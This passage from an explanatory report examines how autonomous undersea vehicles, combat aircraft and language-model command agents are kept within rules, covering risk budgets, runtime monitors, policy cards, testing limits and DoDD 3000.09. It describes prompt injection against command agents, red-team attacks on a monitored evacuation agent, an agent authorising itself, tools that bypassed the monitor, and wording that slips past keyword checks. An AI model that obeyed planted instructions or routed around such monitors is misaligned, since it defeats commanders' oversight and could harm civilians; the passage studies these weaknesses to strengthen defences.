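| Uneven allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 s |
| Sampling from 20 possible outcomes | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481 s |

The older method used almost none of its 5 per cent risk allowance and kept the vehicle much higher than necessary. The sampling planner got slightly closer to the bottom but exceeded the allowance, because 20 samples give only a rough estimate of the risk. It also took almost five times as long to plan the dive as the vehicle would take to make it. Uneven allocation stayed within the allowance and used much of it at critical points, such as the top of an underwater mountain.

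Dividing the risk unevenly produced only part of the improvement. The older method also used a looser bound than the union bound, which would have kept the vehicle high however the risk was divided. In the ridge example, where only the division changes, the vehicle gets 7 metres closer out of 33.

The 5 per cent limit on crash risk also covers only 100 seconds. Dorado maps the seafloor for up to 20 hours at a time, which is 720 such periods. If the risk were divided evenly, keeping the chance of a crash over the whole dive to 5 per cent would mean limiting it to about 0.007 per cent in each period.

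According to MIT News, Williams and colleagues later tested another risk-limiting planner in 10,000 simulations and on underwater gliders during a two-week cruise off Costa Rica. Such a cruise can show whether the routes are sensible, but it is far too short to confirm a 1 per cent limit on risk.

### When the error estimate is wrong

The mathematical guarantee depends on the planner using the right error distribution. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, studied this problem for robots moving among other moving objects. Planners that underestimated their uncertainty systematically broke safety limits, while those that overestimated it could become so cautious that they froze.

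If the standard deviation in the ridge example is really 15 metres, a vehicle whose route is planned to pass 26 metres above the top has about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the ridge on each crossing. The two crossings alone carry more than eight times the risk allowed for the whole mission, but the planning software would still report that the route was within the limit.

The bell curve may also be wrong. In *Motion Planning Under Uncertainty with Complex Agents and Environments via Hybrid Search*, Strawser and Williams found that quick calculations of this kind misjudged the risk for a simulated car-like vehicle with nonlinear motion, and that simulating many whole journeys gave a better estimate.

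Planners also have to widen the margins as a dive goes on. If each leg adds an independent position error with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the total standard deviation is 40 metres after 16 legs. The margin for a 0.05 per cent risk then grows from 33 metres after the first leg to 132 metres after the last, so the vehicle should run the tightest leg soon after a position fix.

This kind of planning is still possible with a learned controller. *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) reports that controllers trained in simulation controlled a real undersea vehicle's position better than a conventional one did. But the planning still requires knowing how far the vehicle strays from its commanded path, and engineers can establish that for a neural network only by measuring it. An update to the controller may change that distance, so engineers should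 recalculate the margins as well as retest the prohibitions.

### Surfacing, stopping or going home

BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) proposes a layer of fixed rules much like the sidecar. It opens with an imagined drone team that finds a target and then stops because a person must make the next decision. An undersea vehicle could also stop, but with no link to a person it might wait until its battery ran out. Fasano and Silva call for aborts and safe states but do not settle which state would be safe for their surveillance vehicle, and each of the obvious choices can go wrong.

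Surfacing gives the vehicle a satellite fix and perhaps a radio link, and in friendly, empty water it is probably the best choice. Near a hostile coast, surfacing could reveal the mission and let an enemy capture the vehicle. In a shipping lane the vehicle might come up under a ship, and under ice it could not surface at all.

An undersea vehicle that stops will drift with the current. In a current of half a metre a second, it drifts 1.8 kilometres in an hour, perhaps into the restricted area it stopped to avoid. Many vehicles also need forward speed for their fins to control depth. Settling on the bottom prevents drift, but the vehicle could land on a cable, get stuck in mud or be found by somebody else.

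Returning home takes energy and reliable navigation, and the vehicle may be turning back because it lacks one of them. Turning back at half charge does not guarantee enough energy for the return, because the vehicle may have to travel against a current. A vehicle that moves through the water at 1.5 metres a second and travels with a current of 0.5 metres a second for ten hours needs 20 hours to return against it. A returning vehicle might also lead a pursuer to the ship that launched it.

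Planners therefore need a fallback for each area and each type of failure. They might order the vehicle to surface at once in home waters, to cross a shipping lane before surfacing, or to leave a hostile coast for a prearranged point before transmitting. The choice depends partly on the vehicle's position, so the order must also cover cases where that position is too uncertain to make the choice.

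The risk budget has to cover the fallbacks too. In the retesting example, the new software's aborts alone would use up a mission budget of 1 per cent.

### When two prohibitions conflict

One requirement might forbid surfacing in a shipping lane, while another forbids staying submerged once the position error could exceed 500 metres. If the error could exceed that limit while the vehicle is in the lane, both surfacing and staying submerged would break a rule. A sidecar that applied both rules literally would then permit no action, even though each rule could have passed its own tests.

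Preventing the conflict is much better than resolving it at sea. If the possible error grows by 50 metres an hour and the lane takes four hours to cross, the vehicle must enter with an error of no more than 300 metres. If the error is larger, the vehicle should get a position fix before entering. An aircraft filter similarly starts a turn well before the fence. Planners can also write the order so that a machine can check it for situations in which no action is permitted.

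A strong current could still stretch the crossing to six hours. People therefore have to decide before launch which prohibition the vehicle should break if it must break one. That prohibition is then no longer absolute, and the requirement should state this.

A fixed ranking of rules can be crude, because a slight breach of the more important rule may do less harm than a serious breach of the other. *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (2024) offers a more flexible method, which generates several plans with different degrees of caution, runs them in a realistic underwater simulation and compares them on several measures of risk. The paper describes the usual approach, choosing the plan with the best average result, as too optimistic for dangerous missions. Such a method could estimate the chance of a collision on the surface and the chance of straying into a restricted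 area below. A commander would still have to decide beforehand how many collisions would be as bad as one violation of another country's waters.

### Replaceable mission software on combat aircraft

The US Air Force is separating mission software from vehicles in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It announced in August 2025 that one of them, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, had begun flying. The Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) reports that mission software from RTX Collins is in flight tests on that jet, and software from Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44A. But Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) quotes an Anduril executive who was still looking forward to flying with Shield AI's software.

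Both suppliers use the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned standard. General Atomics says in *GA-ASI YFQ-42A CCA Flight Milestone* (2026) that it used the standard to connect Collins's software to the jet's own flight control system. The Air Force can therefore change the mission software without redesigning the aircraft.

The US Air Force also buys mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes mission autonomy as "software sold separately". Airforce Technology reports that suppliers will compete in two six-month phases before the Air Force chooses a primary provider, which it expects to do by summer 2027.

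A common standard makes software easier to replace but does not ensure that the replacement is safe. The Air Force's February statement describes the architecture as a way to move software between aircraft and does not mention a component that blocks forbidden actions. A program could exchange data correctly with the flight controls and still send the jet into a prohibited area. Something like a sidecar would have to enforce that limit, and testers would have to repeat their checks for each new combination of software and aircraft. Two programs, each updated four times a year and used on two aircraft, make 16 combinations a year. Using flight tests alone to support a claim that each combination's violation rate is at most 1 per cent would take about 4,800 flights in total, all without a violation.

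The YFQ-42A has also had much more supervision than a vehicle at depth could get. General Atomics said in a statement reported by Air Force Times that an operator on the ground sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours, and that it followed them accurately. The jet had a working radio link, so the flight doesn't show what the software would do without one.

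## Language-model agents in military planning and command

A language-model agent in a command post may search intelligence databases, draft plans and send requests to the systems that task aircraft and guns. It does not fly an aircraft itself, as the mission software on the YFQ-42A does. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results until it finishes the task.

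The agent still has a policy in the sense used for the patrol drones. Its observation is the text supplied so far, and its action is usually a tool call, a written command such as "request launch clearance for flight 12". The mission order is also text, perhaps a paragraph from a staff officer. Unlike the Naval Postgraduate School's mission tables, that paragraph does not list every task and what follows each outcome, so the agent works out its own sequence of steps. Because orders and information both arrive as text, an enemy who plants a sentence in a report may be able to give the agent instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

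### What Agent Network is meant to do

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to give commanders such agents. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options within seconds. The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing and oversight. The first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The project builds on Palantir's work behind the Maven Smart System, which has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

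In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) had described the project more broadly, as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Engineers can enforce the promise about strikes by giving the agents no tool that fires a weapon or orders anyone else to fire. The promise about selecting targets is harder to enforce. If agents filter 400 possible targets and show a commander three, the commander makes the final choice, but the agents have already excluded 397. Engineers cannot build a check for this until someone decides how much filtering counts as selecting.

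The number of agents is also a problem. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official outside the project who welcomed letting people build their own agents but called tracking them all a major challenge. Army Cyber Command is moving more cautiously. Its commander said in October that a human checks all its agents' work for now, and that the command will give them more autonomy as they prove themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

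### A monitor between the agent and its tools

Armed forces will mostly buy language models from suppliers that update them on their own schedule, so they cannot count on retraining a model to obey a rule. They can control the connection between the model and everything else. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, put a monitor on that connection and tested it on simulated casualty evacuations and supply convoys, none of which involved a strike.

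When the agent writes a tool call, the software records the time, the caller, the tool and the details of the call. It then applies the call to a copy of the simulated world and checks the result against the rules. If the result complies, the software carries out the call. Otherwise it rejects the call and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. The checks take about five millionths of a second per call, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to write one.

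The monitor has to keep a record of earlier calls because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. In one example, an agent obtains protected medical status for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line, both of which are lawful. It then amends the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free-text notes mention ammunition. When the aircraft is about to cross the line, the monitor blocks the crossing because a medical aircraft carrying ammunition must not fly under the protective marking. If the monitor checked only the last call, it would treat this as an ordinary flight.

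The monitor checks where people, aircraft and data may go, what must have happened beforehand, and what the text means. It treats computer networks much like terrain, so the same kind of search can check whether a landing zone is too close to an enemy position and whether a casualty's record could reach a partner's computer that should not have it.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks on the evacuation agent, and all nine succeeded without a monitor. Each of the three kinds of check let seven attacks through when used alone, and the best pair let three through. All three together, on the strictest setting, stopped every attack without refusing any of nine legitimate missions. A simpler guardrail that examined each call separately let six attacks through and refused three legitimate missions. The convoy tests gave identical results, but they add little evidence because the researchers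 built them as copies of the evacuation tests.

Randomised versions of the missions then turned up a mistake that the handwritten tests had missed. Two tools looked up the same permission under different names, so the monitor refused all 33 legitimate attempts to open a data feed.

### One rule, step by step

"No strike unless authorisation was given and has not been withdrawn" is a natural rule for an agent that can request strikes. Kekatos and colleagues write their timing rules in past-time temporal logic, a notation for what must already have happened when an event occurs. In that notation the strike rule is

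strike(x) → (¬withdrawn(x) S authorised(x))

Here x is a particular target, the arrow means "requires", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". A strike on x requires that someone authorised it and that nobody has withdrawn the authorisation since. The monitor doesn't have to reread the whole log at each request. It keeps one yes-or-no value for each target and updates it after every event:

permitted now = authorised now, or (permitted before and not withdrawn now)

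Suppose a commander and an agent exchange these messages about two targets, numbered 7 and 8.

| Time | Event | Target 7 permitted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | Agent requests a strike on 7 | No | Refused |
| 10.05 | Commander authorises a strike on 7 | Yes | |
| 10.10 | Agent requests a strike on 8 | Yes | Refused, because nobody has authorised 8 |
| 10.20 | Commander withdraws the authorisation for 7 | No | |
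| 10.25 | Agent requests a strike on 7 | No | Refused |
| 10.40 | Commander authorises a strike on 7 again | Yes | |
| 10.45 | Agent requests a strike on 7 | Yes | Passed on |

Small differences in the formula change which requests pass. The published rule for sharing casualty records requires only that someone granted authority for that casualty and that partner within the past 12 hours, and it has no clause for withdrawal. If a planner copied it for strikes, the 10.25 request would pass even though the commander had called the strike off five minutes earlier. The "since" rule handles withdrawal but has no expiry, so an authorisation given on Monday would still count on Friday. A planner would normally want both a time limit and a withdrawal clause.

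With both in place, the rule is a hard limit on what the agent can do through the monitored tools, whatever the agent's reasoning. But a withdrawal has no effect until it arrives. If jamming delays the 10.20 message until 10.30, the 10.25 request still passes.

Kekatos and colleagues found two more gaps by attacking their own monitor. The agent had access to the tool that grants authority, so it could authorise itself and then act. They fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation and ignoring any that came from the agent. They also found three tools that bypassed the location check and could put a casualty's record somewhere forbidden. They closed those routes and added a test that tries every such tool. An agent barred from the strike tool might similarly message a gun crew through a chat program, and the strike rule would not apply unless the monitor also covered that program.

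### What refused agents did next

Kekatos and colleagues measured how often missions still succeeded, because a monitor that blocked everything would also prevent every violation. They ran 400 simulated evacuations with a scripted planner that searched for the fastest option and had no access to the rules on sharing records.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that broke a rule | 77% | 0% |
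| Missions that delivered the casualty's record | 100% | 85% |

The monitor refused at least one call in 308 missions. In 248 of them (80.5 per cent), the planner then delivered the record within the rules, typically after two extra tool calls. It abandoned the other 60 because it could not reach a permitted facility.

The zero is encouraging but not very surprising, since the researchers built the tests around the rules their monitor enforces, which they acknowledge favours the monitor. The recovery rate of 80.5 per cent also depends on how they wrote the planner. After a refusal over location it tried the next facility, and after a refusal over permission it asked for permission. The rate therefore mostly shows how often a permitted alternative existed, and a language model might be worse at finding one.

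The test on a real language model was brief. It used Llama 3.2 3B, which is very small by current standards, and ran 12 missions in each condition. With a malicious instruction planted in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in six missions without the monitor and in none with it. Without the planted instruction, the figures were one and none. Even with no violations in 12 missions, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 22 per cent. The monitor also refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary mission, so much of the model's activity went into calls that were blocked. A larger model would probably recover better from refusals, but it might also be better at finding a tool that the monitor did not cover.

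The weakest part of the monitor is its check on meaning, which looks for words from a fixed list. An attacker could avoid those words by describing ammunition as "stores for the rifle company". The rule against carrying ammunition on a medical aircraft, like the rule "never mark an ambulance", therefore depends on recognising the object it covers. The software does label a match as a presumption, and the planner can choose whether the monitor refuses the call or refers it to a person.

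### Deny, escalate and log

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file of rules, deployed with an agent, that sets out what the agent may do. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, what the action applies to, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or escalate to a person.

The defence example is a card for an assistant that plans missions for a coalition's drones. It forbids any autonomous use of force and requires escalation before the assistant designates a target. It also enforces deconfliction, which means keeping friendly forces clear of one another's operations and fire. The system records every rule override in a log entry that nobody can alter.

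Mavračić does not list the conditions for this example, but a fuller card for a banking agent shows what they could look like. The agent may make a payment of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.7 and other conditions are met. It must escalate if the score is 0.7 or higher and refuse if the payment matches a sanctions list. The log keeps the rule applied, the amount, the identity-check result and any escalation for 90 days. A military version could record the proposed target, the evidence for it, the rule applied and the officer who approved or overrode it.

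A validation program checks that the card is complete and consistent, for example that its expiry date is not before its start date, but it cannot check whether 0.7 is the right threshold.

How the system applies the card matters more than its format. Mavračić allows a separate gateway to enforce the rules but also describes agents that interpret their own cards. "Deny" is a hard limit if a gateway blocks the call, but if the language model only reads the card, "deny" is just another prompt that the model may misread or ignore. Planners should insist on the gateway for any rule that must not be broken. For the strike rule, the gateway would also need another program to keep the history and report whether the authorisation still stands.

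In the promotional article *Boundary Crossing*, Mavračić imagines three coalition drones flying under different national rules of engagement. One detects a possible target 47 seconds after new rules arrive. Its card suppresses the strike, locks the weapon and alerts the commander. Changing a rule without retraining anything is an advantage, but 47 seconds is not long to check whether the new rule conflicts with an ally's.

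Escalation also uses up people's time. If agents propose 120 target designations an hour to one officer, the officer has 30 seconds for each. The card would record 120 human decisions even if the officer had read none of the evidence.

### Why broad claims about agents fail

The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing for Agent Network. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much such testing could establish. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken, and proposed ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

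| Subject | What testers usually assume | Narrower claims they might support |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the system | Its behaviour falls into known classes; its inputs are known; its connections are fixed | It is fit for one stated role; testers can spot bad steps behind good answers; software checks critical actions beforehand |
| Stability | Repeated tests are comparable; old results stay valid; the goal stays fixed | Testers can tell real change from noise; they can find its cause; people can correct it in time |
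| Combining agents | Parts behave together as they did alone | The whole system has its own test evidence; testers can observe messages between agents; they can trace errors; they can detect new behaviour |
| Supervision | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | None yet, because this needs studies of the people too |

In one of their scenarios, an agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers normally group similar cases and try one from each group. Both proposals fall under "reassign a unit", so testers might try only the harmless one.

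Richard and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence and an argument connecting them, and they consider the argument the weak part. To claim that an agent is safe for use in command, testers would have to argue that their test runs represent whatever it might later do with tools and information that nobody has specified. A bounded mission envelope makes this argument easier. If the agent may only recommend supply routes in one sector, using six listed tools, testers know which situations to sample. Executable constraints require testers to predict even less, because software checks each critical action when the agent requests it.

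This reasoning is persuasive, and the experiments by Kekatos and colleagues support the part about constraints. The envelope is harder to establish. Richard and colleagues borrow the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers can list road types, weather and speeds. They concede that such a list is hard to make for an area of operations with an enemy in it. They also inferred the weaknesses from published practices without testing any agents, and classified programmes may already do better.

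### Different answers from the same agent

Two staffs that give the same agent the same problem may get different plans. A language model's output can vary between runs even on settings that users expect to be repeatable, and an early difference then affects every later step. To measure this variation, testers have to run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory.

An average success rate can hide whether an agent fails at random or only on certain kinds of task. Suppose two agents each complete about 90 of 100 planning tasks within their limits. Agent A has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any task, while agent B always fails on the same ten, all of which involve river crossings. Running each task once would give them similar scores, but running each task twenty times would reveal the difference. The planner could then bar agent B from river crossings, though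 no such restriction would help with agent A.

Variation between runs also makes improvements hard to detect. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than this variation.

Retained memory causes a different problem, because the agent changes while its software stays the same. In another of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch to the next, without marking which entries are sensor reports and which are its own inferences. If it guesses at 02.00 that an unidentified vessel is an enemy minelayer, the relieving officer at 08.00 may see "minelayer" on the display and take it for an observation.

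An agent's accumulated memory can change its behaviour without a software update to prompt a retest. Erasing the memory would restore the tested system but also remove what made the agent useful across watches. Testers could instead keep a frozen copy of the original system, periodically give it a sample of the inputs the working agent receives, and measure how far their outputs have diverged. Corrections also have to reach everything derived from a mistake. If an officer deletes a mistaken "minelayer" label from the picture but another agent has already planned a route around the supposed minefield, the route will still reflect the error.

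### Contracts with a stated probability

Some researchers respond to this variation by writing limits as contracts that an agent must meet at a stated rate. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses a definition in which the share of k consecutive observations that comply must exceed p, and a measure of drift in the agent's behaviour must stay below δ.

Suppose p is 95 per cent and k is 100. An agent that complies 96 times in 100 meets that part of the contract, but an agent with a true compliance rate of only 94 per cent would do at least as well about 28 per cent of the time by luck. *AgentAssay* therefore requires the lower end of a confidence interval from testing to be at least p for an agent to pass. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form assumes independent trials, but runs that share a memory are not independent.

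A contract like this suits a requirement such as "cite the source report for every position", but it would be unacceptable as a limit on unauthorised strikes because it would permit them in four of every 100 requests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore separates hard constraints from soft ones, which an agent may violate if it recovers within a set number of steps.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gateway with a much stronger guarantee. The agent submits a proof with its request, and the gateway admits the call only if the contract will continue to hold. A theorem shows that the contract then holds at every instant, whatever the agent requests, as long as the gateway's models of the tools and their surroundings are right. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) puts assumptions about the surroundings into the contract itself, separate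 from the agent's obligations. For strikes, the contract would require the command system to supply accurate authorisations and the agent to act only on those. An investigator could then tell whether a wrongful strike came from the agent or from a bad authorisation record.

### What an order leaves out

All these methods need a precise rule, and mission goals stated in ordinary language rarely provide one. Kekatos and colleagues start from a standing order that urgent casualties must be evacuated within the hour. Their monitor checks that whenever an aircraft launches for an urgent casualty, someone reported that casualty within the previous 60 minutes. If no aircraft launches, this check still passes, even though the order has been broken.

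| What happens | The order | The monitor's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after 20 minutes, arrival at hospital after 50 | Met | Met |
| Launch after 55 minutes, arrival at hospital after 95 | Probably broken | Met |
| Request to launch after 61 minutes | Already broken, but the commander would still want the flight | Launch refused |
| No launch at all | Broken | Never applies |

The last case shows a limit of the method. A past-time rule can stop an action when something has not happened beforehand, but it cannot make anything happen. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express a duty such as getting the casualty to a surgical facility. The 61-minute case is easier to fix, because late launches can be sent to an officer instead of being refused. But someone has to notice the problem, and the order leaves unclear whether the hour ends at launch, pick-up or arrival.

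Richard and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property engineers have to prove. They advise applying formal checks to the mission's boundaries but not to its goal. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) offers a way to organise this for business agents. A contract describes a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining the task or referring it to a person, and engineers can keep the limits in a separate document with its own version number. Like Fasano and Silva's sidecar, this separation lets the limits stay the same while the task changes.

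Even a secondary limit on a mission can lose part of its meaning when someone turns it into a rule. Suppose a commander orders a planning agent to slow an enemy column without cutting off a town's water. A human planner writes the second part as a rule that the agent may not propose any target within 500 metres of the waterworks. The agent then proposes striking an electricity substation three kilometres away, which complies with the rule but would stop the town's pumps as well as cut power to the enemy's depot. The planner could extend the rule to cover the substation, but only after finding out what it powers. Otherwise, the town's water depends on whether the officer reviewing the plan knows that the substation powers the pumps, or thinks to ask.

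## Rules that require limits on area, time and targets

The planner who barred targets within 500 metres of the waterworks could have chosen 200 metres, or no limit at all. Governments restrict some of these choices. The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers 1970s ship guns as well as newer drones. The directive requires developers to build and test such weapons so that they finish their attacks within an area and a period that match the commander's intentions, but it sets no maximum for either. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade over whether international law should be stricter.

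### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every attack. An officer who decides when and where to launch a drone like Harpy, and against which radars, may have exercised enough judgment even though nobody sees the radar before the drone hits it. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment.

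The duty most like a mission order covers area and time. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and within any other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. For example, a commander might give a search munition three minutes in an area of 5 square kilometres. If it finds nothing in that time, it can self-destruct or request three more minutes. The request requires a radio link, so if the link is jammed, the munition can only self-destruct.

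Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" taking practicable countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated and that its designers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure. The directive's glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not removing all risk by never firing.

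In effect, this is a probabilistic requirement that does not specify the probability. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets none itself. The omission is defensible, because one figure could hardly suit both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts lorries. But the managers of a programme with 300 clean missions, enough to support a violation rate of no more than about 1 per cent, cannot tell from the directive whether that is sufficient.

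| Duty in the directive | What it takes to comply | What a planner can require |
|---|---|---|
| Finish within the set time | A clock | A hard limit |
| Stay within the set area | Position, with a margin for error | A hard limit if navigation is sound |
| Otherwise stop or ask | A clock, position and, for asking, a radio link | A hard limit, if silence means "stop" |
| Respect other constraints | Sometimes an instrument, as for wind speed; sometimes recognition, as for civilians nearby | Depends on the constraint |
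| Avoid unintended engagements | Correct recognition of the target | A probability |
| Work against an adaptive enemy | Tests with decoys, jamming and camouflage | A probability, for the countermeasures tested |
| Allow appropriate human judgment | A person with enough time and information | No agreed measure |

A munition that mistakes a milk tanker for a fuel truck can still stay within its limits on area and time. The duty to stop or ask does not help either, because the software has not detected a problem.

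### Senior review, and when a change needs another

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Before development, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

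The directive exempts some weapons from this review. They include supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel targets. Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis are all used for this kind of defence. The exemption makes sense because an incoming missile leaves little time to respond and the target is usually another machine, but it covers the kind of system that shot down the Tornado and the Hornet. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for any weapon if the military need is urgent.

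An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. The list is good because a change in any of these could make old test results unrepresentative. But it is hard to decide what counts as substantial. For example, a retrained recogniser may have the same structure and list of targets but make different mistakes.

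Smaller changes require tests to show that critical safety features have not degraded. Any new "operating state" needs its own tests, and a change to the "state transition matrix", which shows how the system can move from one state to another, may require retesting the whole system. These rules would work very well for the Naval Postgraduate School's mission tables, where a new arrow from "search" to "attack" would be obvious. But if a munition with a learned recogniser has the states search, track and attack, retraining could change which vehicles move it from search to track without adding a state or an arrow. Testers should treat recognition itself as a critical safety feature, because otherwise they would miss the change.

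### One formation or any tank

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review too. They may engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Fire-and-forget missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. By this test, a missile like Brimstone would be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a column they have seen, and autonomous when they send it to find any tank within a set area.

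Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then look for the tanks one by one. The commander selected one formation, and the drones would now be attacking any tank that might have belonged to it.

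The delay also enlarges the search area. After a time t, a tank that can travel at speed v could be anywhere in an area of π(vt)². At 30 kilometres an hour, 20 minutes gives a radius of 10 kilometres and an area of about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes the area is about 3 square kilometres. A revised directive could therefore require each selection to expire after a set time, which the drone could check with a clock. A planner would choose a short time for tanks on a road and could allow much longer for a moored ship.

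CSIS wants a broader change. It argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. The present directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it might not cover an agent that cuts 400 possible targets to three, even if that choice matters more than anything the missile does later. CSIS is right that this is a gap. The review by three senior officials could cover software whose selections reach a weapon without a person examining the evidence, though reviewing every planning tool this way would be excessive.

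### The changes of 2026

In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them.

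A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply is compatible with the doctrine if the official meant present practice and the doctrine refers to the future. Directive 3000.09 already allows weapons that act under human monitoring, with senior review unless an exemption applies. The doctrine therefore indicates what the Pentagon expects to want, but it does not remove the existing tests or approvals.

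The presidential memorandum of 5 June could change those rules. Its 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell on 3 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says that departments must adopt AI faster while making sure that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. The first version of the directive was in force from November 2012 to January 2023. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews, which would help the rules keep up with the technology, although a weapon that takes several years to develop might have to meet several versions of them.

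A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected in a letter that such a short deadline left doubt about whether the Pentagon had analysed the risks (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He feared that weaker tests and reviews would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Ordinary testing could miss this threat because testers usually check whether decoys make a weapon waste its warhead, not whether an enemy can get a properly working weapon to strike civilians.

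Gallego asked the defence secretary six questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire (including from AI targeting recommendations), whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm.

Congress could make some of the duties harder to remove by writing them into law. A defence bill under discussion in June would have done this for parts of the directive, including some of its testing protocols. It would also have required the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill did not specify what human judgment would involve.

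As of 6 December 2026, the January 2023 text was the latest public version of the directive. The Pentagon may have revised it privately, as it did the targeting doctrine. It is also setting up a command for the weapons the directive governs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new headquarters should reach initial operational capability by October 2027.

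Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tried to set a limit through its terms of supply. In February 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, it insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for this and that people should make the final decision to use force. Forbidding a whole category of use in a contract is simpler than specifying an error rate, but the parties must agree on what "fully autonomous" means, and a supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. The supplier's strongest means of enforcement is to withdraw or restrict the model. The June memorandum tells departments to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify AI that troops depend on without prior approval. The government has a reasonable case, since a commander cannot plan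 an operation around a tool that might be withdrawn partway through, and a model that changes without notice also invalidates earlier tests. But the provision leaves a supplier with little power to enforce its limit once the military depends on the model.

### Britain's limit on tested conditions

The British counterpart is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, which can apply to a planning agent as well as a weapon. The main limit it imposes on a system is the approved operational design domain.

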